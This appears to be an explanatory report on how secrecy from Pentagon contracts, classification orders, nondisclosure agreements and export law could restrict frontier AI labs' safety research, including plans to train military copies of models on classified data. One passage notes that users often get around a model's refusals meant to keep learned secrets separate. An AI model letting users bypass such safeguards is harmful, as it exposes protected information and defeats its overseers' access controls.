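# How secrecy from defense contracts could spread into AI labs' commercial and safety research

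## How defense secrecy attaches to a company's work

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They sell products to the public and publish research on how their models work and fail. Some now also do classified work for the US military, which means handling information that the government has formally marked as secret and that only cleared people with a need to know may see. In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to put AI on its classified networks, as ExecutiveGov reported in *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. ("DOW" is the Department of War, the current name of the Department of Defense.) Such work comes with secrecy rules. Secrecy spillover occurs when a restriction that a company adopts for its defense work ends up limiting research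 or products outside that work.

A researcher at one of these labs may help a military customer and also write safety papers. She can usually publish all of a paper that rests on the lab's own experiments, but what she may publish depends on a presidential order, the contract her employer signed and the forms she signed herself, which cover different material.

### What officials may classify

The White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), or Executive Order 13526, governs classification. President Obama signed it that December, and it is still in force. In August 2026 the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises the classification system, named it as the source of the rules in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). No amendment or replacement had surfaced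 by December 2026.

An official may classify information under the order only if four conditions hold. The official must have written authority to classify. The information must be something that "is owned by, produced by or for, or is under the control of" the US government. It must fall into one of eight subject categories, such as weapons systems or intelligence methods. And the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could do to national security.

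For a private company, the condition about ownership and control matters most. Experiments a lab runs on its own models with its own money belong to the lab, and officials cannot use the order to classify them just because the results are alarming or useful to an army. (By contrast, a statute makes nuclear weapons information, called Restricted Data, secret from its creation, whoever produced it.) The Monday work does meet the condition, because the researcher produces it for the government.

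The word "control" in that test is vague. An earlier White House order, issued in 1995 and since revoked, defined it as the authority of the agency that originates information to regulate access to it. The current order has no such definition, but its definition of government records includes papers that a contractor creates or keeps "subject to the sponsoring agency's control under the terms of the contract". So a lab that signs terms letting an agency decide who sees certain results has probably given the agency an argument that it controls them.

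A researcher on a defense contract may discover something that no official has yet considered for classification, such as that the model reliably misreads one kind of radar image. She has no power to classify the finding. But if she believes it needs classification, she must promptly send it to the responsible agency and protect it as if it were already secret until the agency decides. The agency has 30 days to do so.

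More often, nobody has to make a new decision, because of derivative classification, the duty to treat new material as classified when it reproduces or restates classified information. The order's definition covers "incorporating, paraphrasing, restating, or generating in new form" information that is already classified. Agencies write classification guides that list which elements of a subject must be kept secret and for how long. If the guide for the Monday project lists the model's error rate on a targeting task, that number is classified in her notes and in the appendix of her paper, however she words the sentence around it. When only a small part of a document is classified, the order directs authors to move that part into a separate addendum whenever practicable, so that the rest can circulate.

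The case is harder when a researcher learns from a classified test that a certain phrasing makes the model drop its safeguards, then reproduces the effect on the public version of the model using public data. The second experiment is the lab's own, but the finding she wants to publish may restate a fact that a classification guide marks as secret, and a security officer could treat it as derivatively classified. The order contains no test for research prompted by a classified observation. Two competent readers could apply the same definition to her draft and reach opposite answers, and the more cautious one will tell her to drop the paper.

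Classification by compilation means classifying a collection of unclassified items because together they reveal something secret. For example, ten bug reports about a military planning tool might each be harmless but together show which attack the tool cannot withstand. The order permits this only if the collection reveals an association or relationship that the separate items do not show and that itself meets the standards for classification. The order defines "information" as material that the government owns, controls or has had produced for it, so a survey of published benchmark scores should fall outside the order, though one that also includes results from the Monday project might not.

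Officials may not classify basic scientific research that is "not clearly related to the national security", but this gives a frontier lab limited protection because much safety research is applied work on a particular product. One of the eight categories open to classification also covers "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems" and similar things relating to national security, which is close to what a safety evaluation measures. Owning its research protects a company better than the exemption for basic science does.

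The order instructs officials not to classify information when there is significant doubt, but practice has been less disciplined. In a memo dated October 5, 2026, Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of war, wrote that outdated procedures lead to "incorrect classifications", according to ExecutiveGov. An Air Force notice that August had described high error rates and frequent overclassification among the hundreds of officials who can classify. These mistakes matter to a lab because derivative classification copies them. A contractor's employee must respect a marking even when she thinks it is wrong. She may challenge it, and the order forbids retribution for doing so. An appeal can go to an interagency panel, whose procedures the oversight office, ISOO, revised in *Appeal Procedures for the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel* (2026), but a lab could miss a conference deadline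 while waiting for a decision.

### What the contract adds

A contract can restrict more than the order does, because it can cover unclassified information. The Pentagon's purchasing rules, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), include a standard clause, 252.204-7000, titled *Disclosure of Information* (2016). It bars a contractor from releasing outside its organization any unclassified information "pertaining to any part of this contract or any program related to this contract", whether or not anyone shows that the release would do harm.

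Contracting officers, who sign for the government, insert the disclosure clause when the contractor will see or generate unclassified information that "may be sensitive and inappropriate for release to the public". That instruction comes from the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), a July memo that revised the surrounding rules but kept the clause's ban and its exceptions. The memo's instruction for the companion cybersecurity clause expressly covers purchases of commercial products and services, except those solely for off-the-shelf items, but the instruction for the disclosure clause has no such wording. A lab that sells the military an ordinary commercial subscription may therefore never be subject to the disclosure clause, while a lab that builds something to order very likely will be.

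How much of the Tuesday paper "pertains" to the contract depends on its content. Statistics on how often the model refused a logistics officer's requests plainly pertain to the contract, while a general study of refusals that uses no customer data does not. A paper on a fix that the lab first wrote for the military customer and later shipped to everyone falls in between, but the clause's wording about related programs makes the clause more likely to cover it.

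The clause allows a contractor to release information in three cases. The first is when the contracting officer approves the release in writing. The contractor must request approval at least ten business days ahead and identify the information, the medium and the purpose, but the clause sets no deadline for the reply. The second is when the information is already in the public domain. The third is when the information comes from a project that the contracting officer has determined in writing to be fundamental research.

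The exception for fundamental research was added later and then narrowed. The December 1991 wording, which DFARS's *Solicitation Provisions and Contract Clauses* (2010) still carried, had exceptions only for approved releases and information in the public domain. The research exception appears in the 2013 edition, and the October 2016 wording added the condition that the project involve no covered defense information. That term covers unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires people to safeguard, if the government supplied it for the contract or the contractor developed or used it in support of the contract. Technical information with a military application can qualify, and the rules list data sets, analyses and source code as examples of technical information.

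The exception is based on National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan issued in September 1985 after a dispute over Soviet access to American university science. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, as distinct from proprietary research and from industrial development and design. Under the directive, if the government needs to control the results of fundamental research that it funds, it should classify them. Otherwise they should stay unrestricted, except where a statute provides differently.

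Universities rely heavily on NSDD-189, but it helps a frontier lab less. A safety paper that the lab funds itself is not federally funded research, so the directive does not cover it, though such a paper seldom needs the protection. The lab's work for a military customer, meanwhile, looks like product development, which the directive excludes. Even if a project would qualify, the exception in the clause requires a written finding by the contracting officer, and a lab that did not negotiate for one cannot later declare its own work fundamental.

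Some defense agreements lack the standard disclosure clause. Congress allows the Pentagon to make "other transactions", which are agreements for research and prototypes that fall outside the ordinary procurement regulations. The parties negotiate the terms, so the clause does not apply automatically. An agreement may omit it or contain a weaker or stricter restriction, and an outsider cannot tell which without the text. Negotiated terms can also closely match the standard ones. Textron Systems' *Tailored FAR and DFARS Clauses Incorporated Into Agreement*, an attachment to one of the defense manufacturer's agreements, repeats the opening of the clause's ban almost word for word, with "agreement" in place of "contract".

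A newer rule concerns what contractors tell Congress. On November 20, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14438, the White House's *Protecting the Executive's Privileges and Enhancing Efficiencies in Federal Contracting* (2026). Contractors and subcontractors must now notify the White House and the contracting agency of any congressional request about their communications or work with the executive branch. They must then follow instructions to withhold communications that the executive branch considers privileged. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *New Executive Order Places Federal Contractors Between Congress And The Executive Branch* (2026) that the duty to notify applies even when the request seeks nothing privileged. The firm added that contractors risk losing their contracts if they disobey and may face contempt proceedings in Congress if they obey. The order could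 apply to the researcher's employer if a Senate committee asked how the model had behaved on Monday, but it would not affect the Tuesday paper because it neither classifies information nor restricts publication.

### What the researcher signs

Before anyone may see classified information, the government must find them eligible (the security clearance), and they must sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know. Their employer also needs a facility clearance.

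The standard nondisclosure agreement, Standard Form 312, bars signers for life from disclosing classified information without authorization. It does not impose a general duty to submit manuscripts for review, but signers who are unsure whether something is classified must ask an authorized official before disclosing it.

Prepublication review, the duty of people who have held classified access to submit certain writings to the government before publishing, comes from more specific agreements. The important one here covers sensitive compartmented information, a body of intelligence material with tighter access rules. Its signer must submit:

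- any writing, fiction included, that contains or purports to contain such information;
- any writing that describes activities which produce or relate to it;
- any writing that the signer has reason to believe derives from it.

She must do this before she shows the draft to anyone without the right access, including any co-authors who lack it, and the agency has up to 30 working days to respond. Federal security rules separately require a contractor to obtain review before it publicly releases even unclassified information about a classified contract.

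An author does not have to submit the Tuesday paper to a government reviewer just because she holds a clearance. If she has seen intelligence reports about missile sites and studies how a public model handles medical questions, her paper falls under none of these headings. It would fall under at least one if she studied how models summarize intercepted communications after spending Monday helping analysts do the same work. If a reviewer objects, the author cannot use the order's procedure for challenging a classification, because it excludes documents subject to prepublication review.

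The Supreme Court's 1980 decision in *Snepp v. United States* shows how strictly courts can enforce such a signed agreement. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had promised not to publish anything relating to the agency without its approval. In 1977 he published a book on the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government conceded, for purposes of the case, that the book revealed no classified information. In an unsigned opinion, with three justices dissenting, the Court still ruled that he had breached his duty by skipping the review and that the government could take all his profits from the book. In 2021 a federal appeals court, in *Edgar v. Haines*, rejected five former government employees' broader constitutional challenge to the review system.

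Snepp's agreement was far broader than Standard Form 312, and he had worked inside an intelligence agency, so *Snepp* does not mean that everyone with a clearance must submit everything they write for review. Still, a lab's lawyer who reads the case will notice that Snepp could not defend himself by arguing that his text was harmless.

### Foreign colleagues and the model itself

Export law applies whether or not a lab has a defense contract. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export", which the law treats as an export to that person's home country. Permanent residents do not count as foreign nationals for this purpose. The Commerce Department's export rules do not cover published information or the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish.

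The disclosure clause restricts what employees can share outside the company but lets them discuss the contract among themselves. The deemed-export rule does not restrict published papers, but it can stop an employee from sharing information with a foreign colleague in the same office. For a lab with many foreign researchers, the deemed-export rule may be more disruptive.

A lab can give the military a copy of its commercial model, fine-tune that copy on military data and keep selling the original unchanged. Fine-tuning is further training on new data, and it changes the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Whether the fine-tuned weights become classified depends on the rules for derivative classification. The 2009 executive order on classification defines a document as recorded information in any medium, and its definition of derivative classification includes "generating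 in new form" information that is already classified. This phrase could plausibly describe what training does to classified text, but the order's drafters were thinking of reports and memos. ISOO has since issued guidance, Notice 2026-01, on how agencies should handle classified and controlled information when they use AI systems.

### Three routes out of the defense work

Secrecy restrictions can spread to the rest of a lab through its staff, its model weights, or compliance that goes beyond the rules. In each case, the law requires some of the restrictions and the company chooses the rest.

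Staff can carry knowledge from defense work into a lab's other work. The law requires a cleared researcher to keep classified information from colleagues who lack clearance or a need to know, and to submit the writings her agreements cover for review. If the contract contains the disclosure clause, her employer must also keep information about that contract from outsiders. These rules don't stop her from publishing on other subjects or working on a consumer product in the same week. As a matter of company policy, a lab may still require cleared staff to send every paper to the legal department, or move them off the safety team. It might have sensible reasons, since a researcher cannot always separate what she learned in classified work from what she would have thought of anyway.

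Classification applies to model weights copy by copy, so a company must protect as classified any copy that contains classified information. Fine-tuning a duplicate does not change the original, and the original does not become government property because the government runs it. The rules could differ if the lab trained a model to order for an agency or signed away control of one. Otherwise, a lab that stops describing its commercial model's architecture because the military uses a close relative is withholding more than the classification order requires. A contract term may still require the lab's silence, and anyone who wants to know whether one does has to ask for the contract.

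Uncertainty and uneven penalties are enough to make a lab overly cautious, even when there is no secret or shared model to protect. Under the classification order, a contractor's employee can face sanctions both for negligently disclosing classified information and for classifying information in breach of the order. But a lab risks no sanction for shelving an unclassified paper, because it has classified nothing, while publishing the wrong paragraph may lose it a contract or its staff's clearances. A rational lawyer would therefore advise delay. That advice can become a rule that every paper touching a government use needs sign-off, and researchers subject to it may well believe that the law requires it.

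Lawyers can also help limit secrecy terms. The National Law Review's *A Highwire Act* (2026) advises contractors to compare any new contract language with the text of the November 2026 order about Congress. It recommends that contractors who find language going beyond the order notify the contracting officer in writing and ask the agency to narrow the language or name its authority for the broader term.

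## The Pentagon's agreements with four AI labs and the staff who work on them

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four frontier labs, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company), to build prototypes of military AI tools. Each agreement had a ceiling of $200 million. The companies also promised that their employees would give and receive briefings, take part in exercises and forecast the dangers of future models. Some of the people best qualified to do this work also write the research that the labs publish.

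Most of what outsiders know about the terms comes from a lawsuit. The Intercept, a news site, sued for the contracts under the Freedom of Information Act with help from the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. The group has posted the documents online, and The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, published in September 2026, is the main account of them. The release included OpenAI's contract for use on classified networks but not the other companies' equivalents, and no later release had surfaced by late November.

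OpenAI's agreement came in June 2025, a month before the date The Intercept gives for all four. Breaking Defense (2025) reported it that month, along with a promise from an official at the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) of partnerships with other frontier companies "in the coming weeks". CDAO managed the awards. CDAO (2025) announced all four together on July 14 and gave their aim as "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a task of several steps with little supervision.

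The legal form of these agreements affects what staff may publish. OpenAI's agreement is an "other transaction", according to HigherGov, a database of government contracts. Anthropic described its two-year agreement the same way. The Pentagon's standard disclosure clause therefore binds these labs only if the parties included it. The Intercept's account mentions no term about publishing research, though a redacted page could contain one.

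The $200 million figure is a limit, not a payment. HigherGov lists OpenAI's agreement at no more than $1,999,999. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* also put the Pentagon's obligations under it at about $2 million, less than the $3.5 million from a separate OpenAI contract for "AI platform training". These records may lag or leave out classified work. But if they are roughly right, a lab that lost its prototype agreement over a careless paragraph would lose little current income. Its lawyers would have more reason to worry about future contracts and their colleagues' clearances.

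### What the labs and the Pentagon tell each other

All four agreements provide for the Pentagon and the lab to share information with each other. The Pentagon may give a lab data sets for testing models on military tasks, its plans for adopting AI, and briefings on "operational missions and threats". The briefings' stated purpose is to "inform development / release of technologies". The labs give the Pentagon access to their best language models, comment on its AI strategy, and brief it on how their models perform and where the technology is heading. Google also agreed to brief officials on how adversaries use AI, in unclassified and classified settings.

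The passages that The Intercept quotes do not specify whether the Pentagon's briefings on missions and threats are classified, but some plausibly are. In that case, the contract is only the reason the briefings take place, and the attendees' duty to keep them secret comes from the classification order and the forms they have signed.

Suppose officers tell a lab's product team, in a classified briefing, that a foreign group has found a way to use a model feature to plan attacks. The lab then postpones the feature. The classification order doesn't stop the company from announcing the delay or publishing its own tests of the feature, but the team may not repeat what the officers said. A safety report on the decision would have to leave out the reason for it, so readers could not tell whether the lab had acted on a threat, a bug or a business worry.

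The Pentagon hoped the exchange would allow "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. It is unclear from that phrase whether refinements would stay in the military prototype or also reach the commercial product. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies were also to join tabletop exercises, which are games in which participants talk through simulations of real situations. Staff who don't build military tools would therefore hear about military problems too. A policy employee may go from such an exercise back to drafting the lab's public rules on acceptable use.

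The provision on risk forecasting is the closest to the labs' own safety research. The companies were to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", meaning predictions of what could go wrong with their upcoming models, so that the Pentagon would not be surprised. Safety researchers at these companies study the same question for publication.

Under the classification order's ownership test, officials may be able to classify a forecast that researchers write for the Pentagon, but not one they write on the lab's own initiative from its own experiments. A lab that wants to keep publishing its forecasts therefore has a reason to write the public version first and to record which experiments it paid for.

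Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the forecasts labs have offered so far contain little evidence and dwell on speculative risks that suit the companies. She said the public would do better to rely on independent assessments. If she is right, secrecy would make the problem worse, because outside researchers can't scrutinize a forecast that only the Pentagon has read.

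As the project grew, amendments added items that the companies had to deliver. The government blacked out their descriptions, citing both military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. These redactions limit what the government releases under the Freedom of Information Act, but they do not by themselves restrict what a lab's researchers may publish. Some may protect the companies' business secrets, so the amount of redaction is poor evidence of how much of the work is militarily sensitive.

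### OpenAI's cleared engineers and safety researchers

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI signed an amendment allowing the military to use its models on classified networks. xAI had reached an agreement on classified use four days earlier, according to *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth Calls Claude a Security Risk*. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports that Anthropic had refused to sign without bans on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, that the Pentagon then designated it a supply-chain risk, and that an appeals court upheld the designation in September.

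Under the amendment, OpenAI embeds its engineers with the military to help government employees set up and use the system. The engineers can go to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that direct military operations. The government redacted the full text of the amendment's "System Oversight" section. The Intercept found no such section in the documents on Google and xAI, but the documents on those companies' classified deployments had not yet been released, so the difference may only reflect what was public.

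A released version of an earlier amendment called for models with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that a government lawyer first confirmed that this version was the signed text. But OpenAI says it rejected this wording in a draft, and the Pentagon says no active contract contains it. The February 27 amendment has a section titled "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models", whose text is also fully redacted. The title suggests that OpenAI's staff may be adapting models for national security as well as installing them, which would bring them much closer to the military's problems.

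OpenAI has said more about the staff. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), posted the day after OpenAI signed, promised cleared engineers who would work alongside the government, "with cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop". (Alignment research is about getting models to do what their developers intend.) These researchers would also "help improve systems over time". Their clearances matter most for secrecy spillover because safety and alignment researchers write many of the papers that outsiders use to judge a lab's models. The post does not say how many of these researchers there will be, whether they will keep publishing, or who will check their drafts.

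The staff who work on these agreements will probably have to see sensitive material. OpenAI kept control of what it calls its safety stack, the filters and monitoring programs it runs around a model. The company said it could independently verify that the military stays within three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. Part of that work is running and updating classifiers, programs that flag forbidden requests. When a classifier makes a mistake, someone has to look at the request, which may be classified if it was made on a classified network.

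A cleared researcher might discover in this way that a classifier misses a whole type of dangerous request. Every user of OpenAI's products would benefit from the fix, and other labs would benefit from a paper about it. But even if she reproduced the failure with public data, the classification order would leave it unclear whether she could publish the result.

The agreement does not require OpenAI to keep everything secret. The company published several paragraphs of the contract in its post, and on March 2 it added wording on surveillance. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense* credited OpenAI for the addition but argued that the public needs more information before it can trust the safeguards. Six months later, the contract section with oversight in its title was released fully redacted.

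### Google's deal and its employees' objection

Google chose an arrangement that should expose fewer of its researchers to secrets. In April 2026 it amended its contract to allow classified use. A Google spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Pentagon would get API access to the company's commercial models, without custom work or model development (republished in The Straits Times as *Google allows Pentagon to use its AI in classified military work*). With API access, the Pentagon's own software sends requests to the models. If that is the whole deal, the military's engineers can do the classified part themselves, and the people who build Google's models don't need to see it.

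The separation may be less complete in practice. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, citing The Information, reports that Google also agreed to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request. To do that, someone at Google would have to learn at least what kind of request the filters were blocking. Google's 2025 agreement also provided for briefings in classified settings, which involve staff even if the company develops nothing to order.

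More than 600 Google employees, many of them at Google DeepMind, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai in an open letter to refuse all classified work. Google signed its agreement with the Pentagon the day they sent the letter. The employees' central argument was that under a classified contract, Google's own representatives cannot know how the military uses the technology, so the only way to guarantee that Google is not associated with harm is "to reject any classified workloads".

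The argument matters for safety research as well as for conscience. Researchers improve models partly by studying how they fail in use. If a model misreads an intelligence report on a classified network and no one at the company is allowed to hear about it, the same weakness can stay in the commercial version and no paper will describe it. This can happen without anyone suppressing a finding, because the researchers who would have made it never see the evidence.

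One incident fits the employees' description. According to The Intercept, Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the military had used his company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, and he said he did not know. The Intercept does not report that classification was the reason. A lab may also not know how ordinary customers use its models, since a bank, for example, has no duty to explain what it does with them. But a bank is free to call the lab when something goes wrong, while an officer on a classified network may share classified details only with lab staff who hold clearances and need to know them.

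The employees' proposed solution is weaker than their account of the problem. If Google had refused, its models would have stayed out of classified work, but nobody would have learned more about how the military uses AI. The Pentagon would probably have gone to another supplier, as it did when Anthropic held out.

### The case for clearing safety researchers

OpenAI's arrangement meets part of the employees' objection, because cleared staff can see what their uncleared colleagues can't. They can notice that a model is failing or that someone is misusing it, tell the officers involved, and correct the filters. OpenAI says that other labs have reduced their guardrails for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies, and that its own approach protects better against unacceptable use. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also presented the embedded engineers as a safety measure,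 according to Business Standard's *OpenAI signs pact with Pentagon to deploy AI models on classified network*. On this view, a few researchers accept secrecy so that people who understand the model can watch what the military does with it. A lab that kept its safety team away from classified work to protect its freedom to publish would leave that monitoring to people who know the model less well.

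This is a good argument, but the researchers also need some power to act on what they see. OpenAI says that it can terminate the contract if the government violates the terms, and that it decides which safeguards to run. By contrast, The Decoder reported that Google's agreement gives the company no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions. The agreement describes the system as "not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, thinks that wording has no legal force, because such use would be unwelcome but would not breach the agreement. A Google employee with a security clearance who saw such use could complain, but the company could not claim a breach of contract.

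Cleared researchers also can't share classified details with the public or most of their colleagues. They work for the company selling the product, so Khlaaf's objection that self-reported risks involve a conflict of interest applies to them too. OpenAI conceded part of this in its July 2026 principles for national security partnerships, where it wrote that it "is not elected and is not a government oversight body", but that it can help such bodies understand the technology. The principles cover the company's existing work for the Pentagon, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In August, OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* offered oversight institutions tools, training and expertise.

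Having cleared safety staff is probably better than having none. Outsiders cannot judge how much better while the "System Oversight" section stays secret, though congressional staff with the right clearances might be able to. The two companies' choices also show that the more closely a lab watches how the military uses its models, the more of its researchers have to keep secrets, whatever its contract says. Google's arrangement, at least as the company describes it, leaves its researchers freer to publish but less informed about military use.

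### How many papers would have a cleared author

AI papers often have long lists of authors, so a small number of cleared researchers could appear on a large share of a lab's papers. A simple calculation gives an idea of the scale. Let c be the share of a lab's researchers who hold clearances, and suppose that a paper has k authors, drawn at random from the whole staff. The chance that any one author lacks a clearance is 1 − c, and the chance that all of them do is (1 − c)^k. The chance of at least one cleared author is therefore

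P = 1 − (1 − c)^k

If 5% of researchers have security clearances, a paper with 20 authors has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of including at least one cleared author. With five authors, the chance falls to about 23%. If only 1% of researchers are cleared, the chance for a paper with 20 authors is 18%.

The 5% is only an illustration. The number of employees who do defense work would not give the real figure either, because much of that work is unclassified. Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that the Pentagon had approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work. Employees who support only that product may never need access to classified information.

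Even with the right value of c, the formula overstates the effect, because labs do not choose authors at random. A hypothetical lab might have 1,000 researchers in 50 teams of 20, with 50 people cleared and each team writing one paper. If the cleared people are spread randomly across the teams, about 32 of the 50 papers will have a cleared author. If they are grouped together, they fill two teams and half of a third, so only three papers will have one. A real lab will fall in between, probably nearer the low end, since people who work on the same classified project tend to work with each other.

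Clustering cleared staff in a few teams helps the lab as a whole, but it can badly hurt one field. OpenAI has said that its cleared staff will include safety and alignment researchers. If 20 of a lab's 100 safety researchers held clearances, a safety paper with five authors drawn at random from the 100 would have about a two-thirds chance of including at least one cleared researcher, even if almost nobody on other teams were cleared.

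The calculation also counts every paper with a cleared author, but whether a paper needs prepublication review depends on which agreements that author has signed and what the paper is about. If the agreements covered the subjects of one in ten of these papers, the 64% would shrink to about 6%. The fraction would be higher for a researcher who spends part of her week monitoring military use of a model and the rest writing about how models fail, because her two subjects overlap.

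If a lab made it policy to send every paper with a cleared author to its lawyers, whatever the subject, the full 64% would go through some form of review.

### Whether any lab has held back a paper

None of the reporting on these contracts, including The Intercept's two articles and the reports on Google's deal, describes a paper that a lab delayed or withheld because of them. OpenAI's post on its February agreement doesn't mention one either.

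This is weak evidence that nothing has happened. The reporters were asking what the military had bought and on what terms, not what had happened to the labs' drafts. Procurement files wouldn't show that a researcher had dropped a paper, or cut a paragraph from one, after talking to a lawyer. The labs could settle much of the question by publishing how many of their researchers hold clearances, how many papers they sent for review because of defense work, and how many of those were delayed, changed or never published.

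## Training copies of commercial models on classified data

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing a plan to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. The magazine cited a US defense official who spoke on background, and the Pentagon did not comment. Until then, models on classified networks had processed classified documents only to answer questions about them. Training would put information from those documents into the model weights. The resulting model would closely resemble a lab's commercial product, but most of the lab's researchers could not examine it.

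A copy of a company's model would be trained on classified data in a data center accredited for classified government projects, according to the excerpt in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*. The Defense Department would keep ownership of the data. Company staff with the right clearances might see it, but only in rare cases. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* says the Pentagon wanted to try the method first on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* named OpenAI and xAI as the likely participants, because both had recently signed agreements on classified use.

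These outlets did not report who would own the trained weights. But a model that a company trained for the Pentagon on Pentagon data would probably meet the classification order's ownership test even if the company owned the weights.

### Whether training has begun

As of late 2026, there was no public report that the training had started. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) covered the state of the Pentagon's classified AI in September. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the move away from Anthropic's models was complete, but the article does not mention training on secret data. ExecutiveGov described the agreements that the Pentagon signed with eight companies in May as concerning the deployment of AI on classified networks, which a company can do without training the models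 further.

Some of the evidence is consistent with preparations for such a program. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* that CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, and the defense contractor Leidos would run CoreWeave's cloud inside data centers accredited for intelligence secrets. The plan would need data centers like these, but customers could also use them just to run finished models. OpenAI's February 2026 amendment includes a redacted section on refining "Mission Models". The disputed earlier version that The Intercept obtained described these as models "designed for national security use cases" but did not identify the data that would be used to refine them.

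The chatbots on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, are not products of the plan, although Vincent calls them "government-tuned". They handle controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. OpenAI says that data from the platform stays inside the government environment and does not train its public or commercial models, according to Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026). This promise does not rule out training models that only the government uses, and it does not cover classified networks.

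A classified program could start without an announcement. The record most likely means that the Pentagon has the plan and some suitable buildings, and that outsiders don't know whether a lab has trained any models in them.

### Reading a secret and learning it

A model can work with classified documents without retaining them. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds relevant passages in a library and gives them to the model with the user's question. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) gives the example of an intelligence analyst who asks for the latest count of US warships in the Persian Gulf. The system searches a secure library that she has clearance to use, passes the relevant reports to a commercial model on a secure server, and returns an answer. The model's weights don't change, and operators often set such systems to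 delete the questions and answers when the session ends.

Training a model on classified reports removes a barrier that retrieval keeps in place. With retrieval, an analyst who covers Iraq cannot get reports about China, because the library her model searches contains none. If a single model has learned from both sets of reports, only its refusals can keep them separate, and clever users often get around those. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs a company that prepares documents for such libraries, told German that "compartmentalization goes out the window." Raymond sells the alternative, so he has a commercial interest in this argument. But Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, made a similar point to MIT Technology Review. Engadget summarized his view as being that military staff getting answers above their clearance is a bigger danger than secrets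 reaching the public.

The government therefore has its own reasons to prefer retrieval. It would choose training where retrieval isn't enough, for instance if a model had to recognize a kind of object in sensor images and no public data set contained examples of it.

### One model and its copy

To train a commercial model on classified data, a lab first copies the model's weights into a data center accredited for classified work. Before training begins, the copy is identical to the commercial model and contains no classified information.

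Engineers then fine-tune B′ on a collection D of classified reports. The training program has B′ predict the next piece of a report, measures the error L, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. With θ′ for the weights of the copy and η for the size of the shift, one step is

θ′ ← θ′ − η∇L(θ′; D)

and the program repeats it many thousands of times. If Δ is the sum of all the shifts, the copy ends with the weights

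θ′ = θ + Δ

When a copy of a commercial model is trained on classified reports, only the changes to the copy's weights depend on the reports. If training counts as restating the reports under the rules on derivative classification, the military has to guard the trained copy as it guards the reports. It also has to guard the weight changes, since anyone who has the original model could add them to its weights and rebuild the trained copy. Training the copy doesn't alter the original model, so the lab can go on selling it.

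The part of the model that holds classified information may be quite small. A common fine-tuning method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. A block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights contains about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA typically trains two matrices for such a block, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096, and adds their product to the original weights. Together the two matrices contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the block's total. Engineers could store these additional weights in a separate file, or keep one file for each body of secrets and load only the one a given analyst is allowed to use. This would restore some of the separation that Raymond worries about losing. The published accounts of the plan do not specify a training method.

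### How much a model can retain

The case for guarding B′ depends on how much of D survives in the weights. The best-known measurement comes from Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*. They define memorization through compression. Let H(x | R) be the number of bits it takes to write down a text x with the help of a reference model R, which knows the language but has not specially studied x. Let H(x | R, M) be the number of bits when the trained model M can help too. What M has memorized about x is the difference:

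mem(x) = H(x | R) − H(x | R, M)

If a sentence takes 400 bits with the reference model and 100 bits once M helps, M holds 300 bits about that sentence.

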